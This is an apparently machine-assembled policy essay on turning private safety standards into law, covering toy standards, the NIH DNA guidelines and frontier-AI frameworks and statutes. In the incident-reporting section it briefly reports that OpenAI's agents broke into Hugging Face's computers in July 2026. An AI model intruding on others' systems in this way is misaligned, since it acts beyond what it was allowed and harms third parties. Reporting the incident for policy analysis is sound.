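Maurer proposes that judges look most closely at agreements whose fees raise the cost of each unit sold, because firms tend to pass such costs on in prices. He also wants judges to be wary of standards that require a particular technology and so favour its owners. In his view, they should normally accept a neutral goal, such as fewer dolphin deaths, if each firm can choose how to meet it. His proposal would change the law, so a company can't rely on it as a defence.

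Maurer points out that transparency can help an illegal cartel detect members who cheat on the agreed price. An agency can reduce this danger by collecting cost data from each firm separately and publishing only the totals. AI companies that want to compare safety failures face the same legal question about what competitors may tell one another.

A company may have to reveal trade secrets to show that a process is safe, and its competitors may sit on the standards committee. It can instead give the details to an agency in confidence, but then the public has less chance to check the reasons for the rule, and other firms can't copy the safer process.

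Governments also have secrets. An intelligence agency may know that a group is trying to obtain a particular pathogen, but it can't tell a committee whose members lack security clearance. Officials could add the pathogen to a control list without saying why. Suppliers would then know what to screen for, but not how worried to be or whether a cheaper precaution would be enough.

### Officials on private committees

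An official who spends years on a committee may start to see a hazard the way its members do, which is one route to regulatory capture. Recommendation 78-4 is meant to give agencies the committees' knowledge without that loss of independence. It grew out of a study by Robert Hamilton, which Harter (1979) had planned while on the Conference's staff.

The Administrative Conference of the United States advised agencies to send a qualified employee to each committee in which they had a significant interest. The employee should present the agency's views and share information, but should have no power to vote or commit the agency. An employee who had helped develop a standard could later advise the agency about it, but should not help decide whether to adopt it unless nobody else had the expertise. The Conference also warned agencies not to dominate the committees.

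Before proposing its own rule, an agency should normally ask an active committee to consider the problem, and make that request public. If the committee promptly produces an acceptable standard, the agency can incorporate it or decide no rule is necessary. If the committee is slow or its response is inadequate, the agency should write the rule itself. This gives a committee a reason to share what it knows early, while it can still influence the result.

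The Conference wanted agencies to examine standards that rest on judgement more closely than those that define terms or test methods. It told them to check whether products that met a standard had still injured people, who had voted against the standard and whose interests they represented, and whether it might harm competition. These checks are useful because manufacturers on a committee can broadly agree on a standard while consumers and workers have little say.

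The recommendation covers only standards that come from an open consensus process, and it has no legal force. When the Administrative Conference of the United States (2012) published a later set of recommendations, it explained that agencies, Congress and the courts decide whether to carry them out.

One of those later recommendations, 2011-5, concerns incorporation by reference. The Administrative Conference of the United States noted that some agencies had made their rules easier to update by taking part in private standards work, which let them anticipate revisions. OMB used the recommendation in 2016 when it revised its advice on public access to incorporated standards.

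Federal policy on voting has moved away from the 1978 advice. By 1998 OMB was encouraging agency representatives to vote at every stage unless the law prevented it, and the 2016 revision of its circular also encouraged them to help govern standards bodies. Some officials had worried that serving on a private board might break the criminal law on conflicts of interest. Jacob Lew, then OMB's director, reported that government lawyers had found such service appropriate.

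The Consumer Product Safety Commission kept its ban on voting for longer. Its staff could attend meetings and give opinions, but not vote or take leading roles. After GAO recommended a more active role, the Commission proposed to lift both restrictions. Some commenters warned that this would have a "chilling effect" on frank discussion. One feared that a negative vote from the Commission's staff could discredit a standard that everyone else supported, and that manufacturers might stop taking part.

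As Pollitzer and House explain, the Commission replied that its staff already stated their views openly, sometimes by abstaining with a comment, and that it knew of no case where this had harmed discussion. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that frank opinions would harm discussion, but it doesn't fully address capture. A staff member who has voted for a standard may find it harder to tell the agency later that the standard is too weak.

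The Consumer Product Safety Commission changed its rules in February 2016 but kept some safeguards. Staff need approval before they can vote or lead a group, and their votes don't commit the Commission. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Membership criteria*, commissioners, their special assistants and the general counsel's staff can't join private standards groups because they make or advise on the final decisions. The Commission's *Commission Meeting Minutes* show that the commissioners also asked for a staff report on the new arrangements after 14 months. They agreed to keep the report for official use only, which makes it harder for other agencies and the public to learn whether voting produced better standards.

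## The proposal that regulation follow private standards by about six months

Officials who sit on a private committee know well in advance what its standard will require, but the public benefits only if their agency acts on the finished text. Under one proposal, private bodies would write a standard and keep revising it, and a government rule based on each version would take effect about six months later.

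Loke found that governments usually codify rules after private actors have made the first attempt. The proposal's new element is that the government announces the lag in advance, so firms can plan around it. Maurer, who wants private and public efforts to run in parallel, warns governments not to crowd out private standards too early, "and perhaps not at all". But *The New Self-Governance* doesn't specify how many months should separate a private standard from the rule.

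### What the promise is supposed to do

Under the proposal, firms write standards first, and the promise of regulation gives them two reasons to keep writing. Their standards will soon bind competitors who ignored them, and if firms produce nothing, officials will write the rule without their input.

A short lag also makes it cheaper to adopt a standard early. Suppose a new safety test costs each company $100,000 a month, and some companies won't run it until the law requires it. A company that starts at once spends $600,000 more than those rivals if the requirement takes six months to arrive, and $2.4 million more if it takes two years. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, an opinion article in favour of New York's law on frontier AI, similarly argues that careful companies come under pressure to skip safety steps when competitors skip them and reach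 the market first.

During the six months, officials can see what happens when companies follow the standard. They may find that a test gives inconsistent results, or that a requirement is too expensive for small firms. They can then copy the text or correct it. By the time the rule takes effect, the private committee should be working on its next revision, so its members still have a reason to meet.

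Whether firms respond this way depends on why they are writing the standard. If regulators promised only to regulate in six months, firms that hoped to prevent regulation would have a reason to quit. But if regulators promise to adopt the firms' text in six months unless it is inadequate, those firms have a reason to finish it, because the text will largely determine the rules they have to obey.

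### The arithmetic of the lag

If a trade body revises its standard every 12 months and regulation follows six months later, the private standard is ahead of the rule for six months after each revision and identical to it for the next six. With no lag, the two are always identical and the private standard is redundant. With a lag of 12 months or more, the rule is always behind, because the trade body has published a newer edition by the time the old one becomes law.

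If the private body revises its text every T months and the rule follows L months after each revision, the private text is ahead for a fraction L/T of the time, up to a maximum of 1. With a six-month lag, a standard revised every four years would be ahead only an eighth of the time, so the right lag depends on how often the private body revises its text.

The drawback of the lag is that firms outside the private standard can ignore each revision until it becomes law. If these firms make up 20 percent of the market, a six-month lag leaves 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 market-years uncovered per revision. That is equivalent to the whole market operating without the new requirement for a tenth of a year. A 24-month lag leaves 0.4 market-years uncovered. With annual revisions and a 24-month lag, firms outside the standard can always ignore the two latest revisions.

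Market-years measure sales rather than risk. A terrorist needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, and if the careless firms are the ones that refuse to join, a fifth of the market could account for most of the risk.

Waiting also has a benefit, since some mistakes will come to light before they become law. A simple model can weigh the two effects. The expected cost of a revision is

s × h × L + q × D × 2^(−L/H)

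where s is the share of the market outside the private standard, h is the yearly harm if nobody follows the revision, and L is the lag in years. The revision contains a serious mistake with probability q, and D is the cost of making that mistake law. The chance that the mistake is still hidden halves every H years.

Suppose 20 percent of the market is outside the standard and h is $50 million a year. Suppose also that one revision in ten contains a serious mistake, that the mistake would cost $200 million if it became law, and that the chance it remains undetected halves every four months.

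| Lag | Harm from firms outside the standard | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| 6 months | $5 million | $7.1 million | $12.1 million |
| 12 months | $10 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 24 months | $20 million | $0.3 million | $20.3 million |

The best lag in this example is about eight months, but six or twelve would be nearly as good. It would fall to about four months if 40 percent of the market were outside the standard, and rise to about 16 if only 5 percent were. The case for six months is strongest where a sizeable minority of firms won't join and mistakes show up quickly. If the disaster is rare, six months of use may show that a requirement is impractical but will provide almost no evidence about whether it prevents the disaster.

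### The 180-day rule for toys

The United States already has a law with almost exactly this lag. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made most of ASTM F963 mandatory from February 2009. ASTM F963 is a private toy standard that covers hazards such as magnets, cords and loud noises. The Act also set a procedure for later editions of the standard.

When ASTM revises the standard, it must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The revision becomes binding 180 days after that notice unless the Commission tells ASTM within 90 days that the change doesn't improve safety. If the Commission objects, the existing standard stays in force. The Commission can also adopt only a section of a revision.

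Under the toy law, the private text becomes law unless the Commission acts to stop it, whereas under ordinary US procedure nothing changes until an agency finishes a rule. The Commission still publishes a notice so that companies know which edition applies, but it can use a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage and takes effect unless someone raises a serious objection.

The procedure has worked on schedule. The 2011 edition became mandatory in June 2012, the 2016 edition in April 2017, the 2017 edition in February 2018 and the 2023 edition in April 2024. The Commission has also used its power to object. When ASTM's 2008 edition dropped the requirements for toy chests, whose heavy lids can fall on children, the Commission accepted the rest of the edition but kept the old toy chest requirements in force.

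ASTM's private text has spent little time ahead of the law, though. After the 2007 edition, ASTM issued new ones in 2008, 2011, 2016, 2017 and 2023, or about one every 38 months. At that pace, a six-month lag puts the private text ahead only about 16 percent of the time. The committee's members still had good reason to stay, and they did, because their next edition would probably bind every toy company in the country. This suggests that a private standard doesn't have to be ahead of the law much of the time, as long as the law continues to be based on it.

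Toys are an easier case than pathogens or frontier AI. Toy injuries are common enough for a committee to learn from them, and the Commission can recall a dangerous toy. The industry had also been writing standards for decades before Congress made them mandatory.

### How long governments have taken elsewhere

Recombinant DNA is the best-known case of a government adopting a private safety text fairly quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to pause certain experiments. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, California, and recommended resuming the work gradually, with reviews of possible risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its guidelines in June 1976, 16 months after the meeting. According to the National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026), the conference's principles on containment, risk assessment and transparency directly informed the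 guidelines.

The government had been involved for longer than sixteen months. The scientists who called for the pause had also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee, and NIH did so before the conference met. Officials therefore didn't have to start from nothing when the private recommendations appeared.

The other cases in the table differ a lot in what the government text could do. For frontier AI, the table counts from September 2023, when Anthropic, an AI company, published the first version of its safety framework. A California law requiring large developers to publish such frameworks took effect in January 2026.

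| Case | Private text | Government text | Lag | Whom the government text bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Asilomar recommendations, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 16 months | Institutions with NIH funding |
| Gene synthesis, guidance | IASB code, November 2009 | HHS guidance, October 2010 | 11 months | Nobody |
| Gene synthesis, funding condition | IASB code, November 2009 | OSTP framework, April 2024 | More than 14 years | Researchers with federal life sciences grants |
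| Frontier AI | Anthropic's framework, September 2023 | California law, January 2026 | 27 months | Large AI developers |
| Toys | ASTM F963, 2023 edition, October 2023 | Federal toy standard, April 2024 | 6 months | Anyone who makes or imports toys for the US market |

Only toys come close to six months, and they are the one case with a deadline written into law. In the gene synthesis rows, the lag depends heavily on which government text one counts. For frontier AI, 27 months is a long time, because companies now release new leading models within months of one another.

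The comparison between toys and the other cases isn't entirely fair, because Congress had already made an earlier edition of the toy standard mandatory and the Commission only had to update a rule. NIH, HHS and California were each writing their first text on the subject. The proposal would probably need two timetables, a longer one for the first rule and six months for later revisions.

### What followed the NIH guidelines

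Because NIH could bind only the institutions it funded, critics feared that companies would ignore the guidelines. Hadshar (2023), in *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity*, reports that companies may have complied more carefully than universities did. The evidence comes mainly from an interview with Paul Berg, who helped organise the Asilomar conference. Berg thought companies were afraid of their neighbours, because their laboratories stood in the middle of communities and residents would have picketed a plant that openly broke the guidelines. Companies also had more money than universities to spend on secure buildings.

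If Berg is right, the market-years calculation exaggerates the gap in this case, since firms outside the government's reach were effectively covered. But this is one organiser's recollection, and Hadshar gives the claim only 60 percent confidence. The claim also depends on neighbours knowing what a laboratory does. Hadshar points out that a rich person in the United States could legally build a pathogenic flu virus in a basement for peaceful purposes.

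The guidelines may also have prevented stricter regulation. Critics and supporters widely believed that the guidelines made further regulation less likely, and one of the Asilomar organisers told Hadshar that this was partly the aim. Hadshar also quotes a history of the NIH committee that oversaw the guidelines, according to which the committee's existence "obviated the need for more restrictive governmental legislation". Hadshar is 70 percent confident that voluntary standards prevented regulation in this case. The whole report took about 40 hours, so these percentages are rough.

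A quick government response can prevent a stronger one, because legislators who see that officials have adopted the scientists' advice may not ask whom it binds. The six-month proposal avoids this only if the government issues a rule that legally binds the whole market, rather than guidance or a condition of funding.

Crowding out probably did little harm in this case. Recombinant DNA research turned out to be less risky than people had feared, and NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines, as the scientists had intended. The toy law would have made that harder, because it lets the Commission reject a revision that doesn't improve safety, and relaxing a requirement usually doesn't. If the government copies precautions for a new and poorly understood hazard, it also needs a way to loosen them if the hazard proves smaller than expected.

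### Six months is too short for an ordinary rule

A US agency can't normally meet the proposed deadline, because GAO found that a federal rule takes about four years on average. If a private body revised its standard every year and an agency needed four years to copy an edition, the rule would be four editions behind on the day it took effect. If the agency then started on the latest edition, the old rule would be seven editions behind just before the new one replaced it.

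Some of this delay is built into the process. Under Executive Order 12866, which governs how the White House reviews regulations, an agency should normally allow at least 60 days for public comment on a significant rule. The White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final version. A major rule, such as one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. These steps can add up to 300 days, not counting the time to write the rule or read the comments.

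Agencies can move faster when Congress tells them to. After the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, Congress passed a law in June 2002 requiring rules on who could possess dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rules took effect on 7 February 2003, less than eight months later. HHS did this by issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency responds to public comments. It also had an earlier set of rules to build on, and few people wanted to be seen delaying a response to the attacks.

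Tucker argued in Issues in Science and Technology that one reason to prefer voluntary guidelines backed by government policy is that formal rules take a long time to write and are then hard to change when the technology changes. A rule that updated automatically about six months after each change to the private standard would answer much of this argument. But automatic updating requires a statute, so an agency can't guarantee that schedule until Congress acts.

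### A promise the government may not keep

Firms have good reason to doubt a promise that depends on an agency's diligence. HHS's DNA guidance, for example, took 13 years to replace despite a promise of regular reviews. If a company thinks a rule is equally likely to arrive in six months or in four years, it should expect an average wait of 27 months, which removes much of the incentive to adopt the standard early.

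The promise that regulation will follow in about six months is more believable if a revised private standard becomes law even when the agency does nothing, as it does under the toy law. The Commission doesn't have to find staff or persuade the White House before the waiting period begins. OSHA, by contrast, turned many private standards into regulations when it was new but has no quick way to adopt later editions, so some of its health standards are outdated.

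An automatic deadline removes the risk of delay, but a busy agency may then let a bad revision through because nobody had time to read it. The Commission has 90 days to decide whether a toy standard improves safety, which is reasonable for a few changes to a familiar document but would be very little time to judge a new method for finding dangerous DNA sequences. Officials who sit on the private committee can start their review earlier, and their participation is probably necessary for complex standards.

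No statute can bind a future Congress, so firms can never be certain that a law will last, but they don't need to be. A company deciding whether to buy new equipment this year mainly cares about the next few years, and Congress rarely repeals a working safety law that quickly.

### Weak standards written to be copied

A company might support a demanding standard while it is voluntary and resist the same standard once it knows the text will become law. Gene synthesis offers some evidence of this. Maurer, who was on the other side of the standards war, says that the US government issued its weaker draft in 2009 "under heavy lobbying from the American firms", just after those firms had announced a stricter protocol. Such lobbying would make commercial sense, because a company can stop following a voluntary protocol, but not a law, if business is bad.

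If the government promised to copy the private text, firms could no longer have a strict code for publicity and a lax rule for enforcement. They would have to choose one level for both, and many would choose the lower one. The ratchet effect, in which firms hide what they can do so that regulators won't require it, would also encourage them to write weaker standards.

The government can counter this by making rejection expensive. Suppose a strict standard would cost an industry $20 million and a weak one $10 million. If the agency rejects the private text, it writes its own rule, which costs firms $60 million because officials know less about the equipment. A weak draft that the agency rejects with probability p has an expected cost of

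$10 million + p × $50 million

This exceeds $20 million when p is above 0.2, so the strict standard is cheaper as long as the agency catches more than one weak draft in five.

The toy law lacks this feature. When the Commission rejects a revision, the old edition, which manufacturers already comply with, stays in force, so an industry risks very little by proposing a weak revision. The Commission can write stricter toy requirements of its own, and the Act tells it to seek the highest feasible level of safety, but that process is much slower. A version of the law for more dangerous technologies should let the agency impose a stricter temporary rule as soon as it rejects a private draft.

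The proposal would work only if officials could recognise a weak draft. The rival forestry standards show how hard that can be. A short list of tests that every standard must pass would help. For gene synthesis, officials could send suppliers fake orders, as the IASB once considered doing, and reject a standard if the suppliers following it filled too many.

### Private bodies making law

Automatic adoption gives a private committee a good deal of public power. Its unelected members decide what every firm must do, including firms that had no vote.

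US courts have considered this problem. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. In 2025 the Court allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's financial projections when setting charges for telephone companies, because the agency kept control of the decision. The toy law should be easier to defend than the coal law, since the Consumer Product Safety Commission can reject any revision. A critic could reply that letting the 90 days for rejecting a revision pass is hardly a decision. An agency's role would be easier to defend in court if it published a short explanation each time it accepted a revision.

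Maurer offers a more theoretical defence of private power. When a few large retailers compete on quality rather than price, they have to please their customers, who become a "shadow electorate". He notes that about as many Americans regularly shop at the retail chain Target as vote in midterm elections. This argument has some force for tuna or toys but much less for synthetic DNA, because the customers are laboratories and the people at risk aren't customers.

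A better defence is to open the committee to those people. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for governing AI through voluntary consensus standards, written in open processes with many kinds of participants. They call this a "second-best" approach, for a world where practical constraints rule out ideal governance. Openness matters even more if the standard will become law, and a six-month rule could be limited to bodies that meet OMB's tests for balance and due process. But open committees are slower than small trade bodies, so this safeguard would make annual revisions much less likely.

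The government would also have to decide which private body to follow. Congress named ASTM in the toy law, which gives one organisation a permanent advantage over any rival. The choice would have been difficult during the DNA companies' standards war, because picking one code would have ended the war before anyone could learn from it what firms can afford. If the government waited for a winner, it would have to give up the six-month deadline. It could instead accept any standard that passed the same tests, as the Global Food Safety Initiative did for supermarkets.

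### When industry writes nothing

If firms never write a standard, the government has nothing to copy. This may be the usual situation, since Loke began with 20 leads and kept only six cases. The successful efforts followed events that made the danger seem real, such as the outbreak of war or worrying experimental results. An attempt in nanotechnology failed, and Loke notes that the risks there seemed less immediate. A government that waits for industry will therefore tend to act late on hazards that have not yet alarmed people.

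Even a well-designed deadline for regulators has an effect only when the private body revises its standard. The toy law sets out what the Commission must do within 180 days of a revision, but sets no schedule for ASTM's revisions. ASTM issued no new edition between 2017 and 2023, so the automatic procedure produced nothing for about six years.

Congress can set a deadline for the private body too, as it did in its 1990 law on garage doors. The same arrangement would suit the six-month proposal, with the agency starting work on its own if industry hadn't published an adequate standard by a fixed date.

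The agency might be able to start from existing text. In 1995 a white supremacist named Larry Wayne Harris obtained plague bacteria by mail order. Congress responded in 1996 by telling HHS to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the rules took effect on 15 April 1997. According to Hadshar, officials chose the original regulated agents from a list that the Australia Group, an informal group of countries, had written for export controls. They also consulted experts inside and outside government.

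HHS had its rules in force about two years after the incident, without waiting for a private standard. The rules' list of known agents doesn't cover new threats, a lasting weakness that Hadshar identifies as common in biological standards. But they applied to everyone who shipped a listed agent, whether or not they belonged to a trade body or received a federal grant.

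## Company safety frameworks and law for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In the United States, companies wrote safety rules for these models two years before any state did. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and matched each level of danger with safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

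Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also founded an industry trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 on a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards.

### From promises to statutes

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state which risks it would consider intolerable. Some companies missed the deadline. The first legal texts followed later in 2025.

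| Text | Date | Months after Anthropic's policy | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 8 | Nobody, legally |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 22 | Companies that sign it, as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Signed September 2025, in force January 2026 | 24 and 27 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on large ones |
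| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 | 27 and 39 | Large frontier developers |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Law by September 2026 | At most 36 | Frontier developers |

SB 53 itself is better evidence that legislators copied the companies than these dates, which don't show it. The law's central duty is to publish the kind of document that several companies had already written. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it said the requirements would formalise what it and other leading developers already did.

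But SB 53 also drew on earlier public-sector work. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Their advice covered transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53.

Later bills borrowed at least as much from California's SB 53 as from the companies' frameworks. Utah's HB 286 would have covered developers that used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). It put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year and gave them 15 days to report a safety incident. All three numbers match SB 53. OpenAI encourages states to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws, and such borrowing would become more common if they did.

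The EU code resembles the company frameworks for a different reason. The AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, so the code would have needed something like a safety framework even if companies had never invented one. Companies also commented on the drafts, so its drafters probably borrowed some material directly from the frameworks.

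### Stopping, and reporting accidents

The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds. Under the EU code's version of this promise, a company that signs may proceed with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and it must explain its criteria and reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

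California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the developer decides what the framework contains. If it contains no pledge to stop, the company has no duty under SB 53 to stop. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law took California's approach.

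The law went further on incident reporting than the companies had. The Seoul signatories made only general promises to share information with governments. Under the EU code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California allows 15 days in most cases and 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours.

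The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI learned from this failure that the earlier texts did not require prompt written notice to organisations in Hugging Face's position. In OpenAI's statement of 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks for a law requiring it.

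### Voluntary promises as an argument against law

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation twice, and had a published safety framework for most of that time. In 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a licensing system. By March 2025, according to Axios (2025), leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China. That month OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. In them, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, suggested a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government that would also protect participants from state laws.

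This is the clearest case of an AI company offering a voluntary arrangement as an alternative to legislation. California still enacted SB 53 six months later.

The Trump administration also opposed state laws before it had a voluntary text of its own. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast credits the letter with helping to stop it.

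The White House published its alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI), on 29 September 2026. Companies that sign promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor and appoint a board committee to oversee these measures. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign.

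The accord has more outside checking than Responsible Care had in its early years, but not much more detail. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies are supposed to settle such details at regular meetings. On 3 December they agreed with the administration to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

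Some supporters hope the accord will reduce demand for a law. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that it could be flexible and still give the government a way to punish bad actors, "thereby quelling some of the concerns" behind calls for regulation. The Federal Trade Commission would impose the punishment, because it can act against companies that break public promises. That threat is more credible when the promise is specific. A company that promised to hire an auditor and never did has plainly broken its word, but lawyers could argue for years about whether its controls were "robust". The accord's text leaves more room for a law than some of its supporters do. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry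 Leaders*.

So far there is little sign that the accord has eased concern about AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though some were presumably thinking about electricity bills. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills and drafts, some of them bipartisan, have circulated in Congress in recent weeks. They include proposals for federal safety standards and continuous independent evaluation. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued for legislation by saying that the actions of one signatory, Nvidia's chief executive, showed why he couldn't be trusted.

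Two months is too short to judge the accord's effect. It could still matter in a close vote, or if President Trump cites it when he vetoes a bill. Experiments on public attitudes suggest that voluntary programmes reduce support for strict rules most when every company joins, and here some large ones stayed out. The White House fought Utah's bill seven months before the accord, so the accord can't have caused its opposition to regulation. The accord and that opposition probably both come from the same preference for light regulation.

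### OpenAI asks for a law

Three weeks before the accord, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane wrote that industry standards "would complement—not replace—mandatory federal safeguards". He also endorsed four California bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that the company had lobbied against some of them.

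Private standards do not always lead companies to resist laws. OpenAI had a safety framework and was planning a joint standards body, yet it wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". It attributed its change in position to the recent jump in capabilities. The Hugging Face attack and the public alarm that followed probably also contributed.

The endorsements required less of OpenAI than they appear to. All four California bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed two the same day. In Washington, OpenAI supports the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on frontier AI, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company hasn't endorsed the whole bill. OpenAI's position will be easier to judge when a strict bill comes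 close to passing.

Critics close to the White House say the large AI companies want rules that protect their dominance by raising costs for smaller competitors. Lehane answers that the requirements should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier, not to start-ups. If Congress writes the law that way, most of the cost would fall on OpenAI and its closest rivals. The criticism would be stronger if the law's thresholds stayed fixed while smaller companies grew past them.

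### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 had come into force eight weeks earlier, and the timing alone might suggest that the law had made the private standard redundant.

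Although the order of events fits the idea that SB 53 made Anthropic's pledge redundant, it couldn't have done so, because no American law required anyone to pause. Anthropic in fact blamed the absence of a law. The company argued that stopping alone wouldn't make the world safer if less careful developers carried on, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. It also said some of the strictest safeguards were impractical without cooperation across the industry.

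Critics thought Anthropic abandoned its promise as soon as keeping it might have put the company at a disadvantage. Transformer called its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic should have accepted falling behind, but they agree that competition made the pledge hard to keep. OpenAI also made allowance for competition in its framework. In April 2025, before any American frontier law had passed, it added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

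SB 53 could still weaken private promises in another way. It requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so every ambitious promise in the framework creates a risk of breaking the law. A cautious lawyer would delete the promises the company might not be able to keep, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the change with a justification within 30 days. There is no public evidence that this worried Anthropic, but the incentive applies to every company the law covers. A legislature could remove it by setting minimum requirements for what the frameworks contain.

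The law hasn't stopped companies from writing standards. Anthropic's new policy replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies had first wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are now going ahead without it and hope to launch by early 2027.

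The proposed body is modeled on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. The comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is, because most brokers must belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Without a statute, an AI developer that dislikes the new body's standards can leave or refuse to join, as Blue Heron and GENEART did when they declined to join the first DNA screening code.

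### Europe's law waits for its standards

The EU passed its AI law before the detailed standards existed, as it did for toys and machinery. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and leaves the technical detail for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC.

The standards missed the Commission's deadline of April 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies complained that they would have to comply with requirements nobody had explained. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay for job-applicant software is 16 months.

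The late standards were an official reason for the postponement. The Commission's November 2025 proposal linked the start of the duties to the availability of standards. A private body can therefore delay a law even after it has passed, without any company having to argue against it. The standards could have been late without anyone stalling, because European standards committees need broad agreement and this subject was new to most of them. But some committee members work for companies that benefit from the delay, which is a good reason to set a fallback.

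If the standards bodies don't deliver the standards, the Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself. The EU postponed the duties instead.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI avoided this problem. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and about a thousand people and organisations took part. The experts started in September 2024 and published the final text in July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties began. They could work faster than CEN and CENELEC because the chairs decided on the wording without needing a vote of national standards bodies. But companies could refuse to sign the code. Meta did, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both must still comply with the Act, but they have to demonstrate their compliance in another way.

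Voluntary commitments continue in Europe. In November 2026 France, Canada and four other countries signed a "Paris call for AI safety and security" with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to follow common technical standards and permit some independent testing. The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge. It may be most useful for extending similar practices to countries that the AI Act doesn't reach.

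### Proposals to join the two systems

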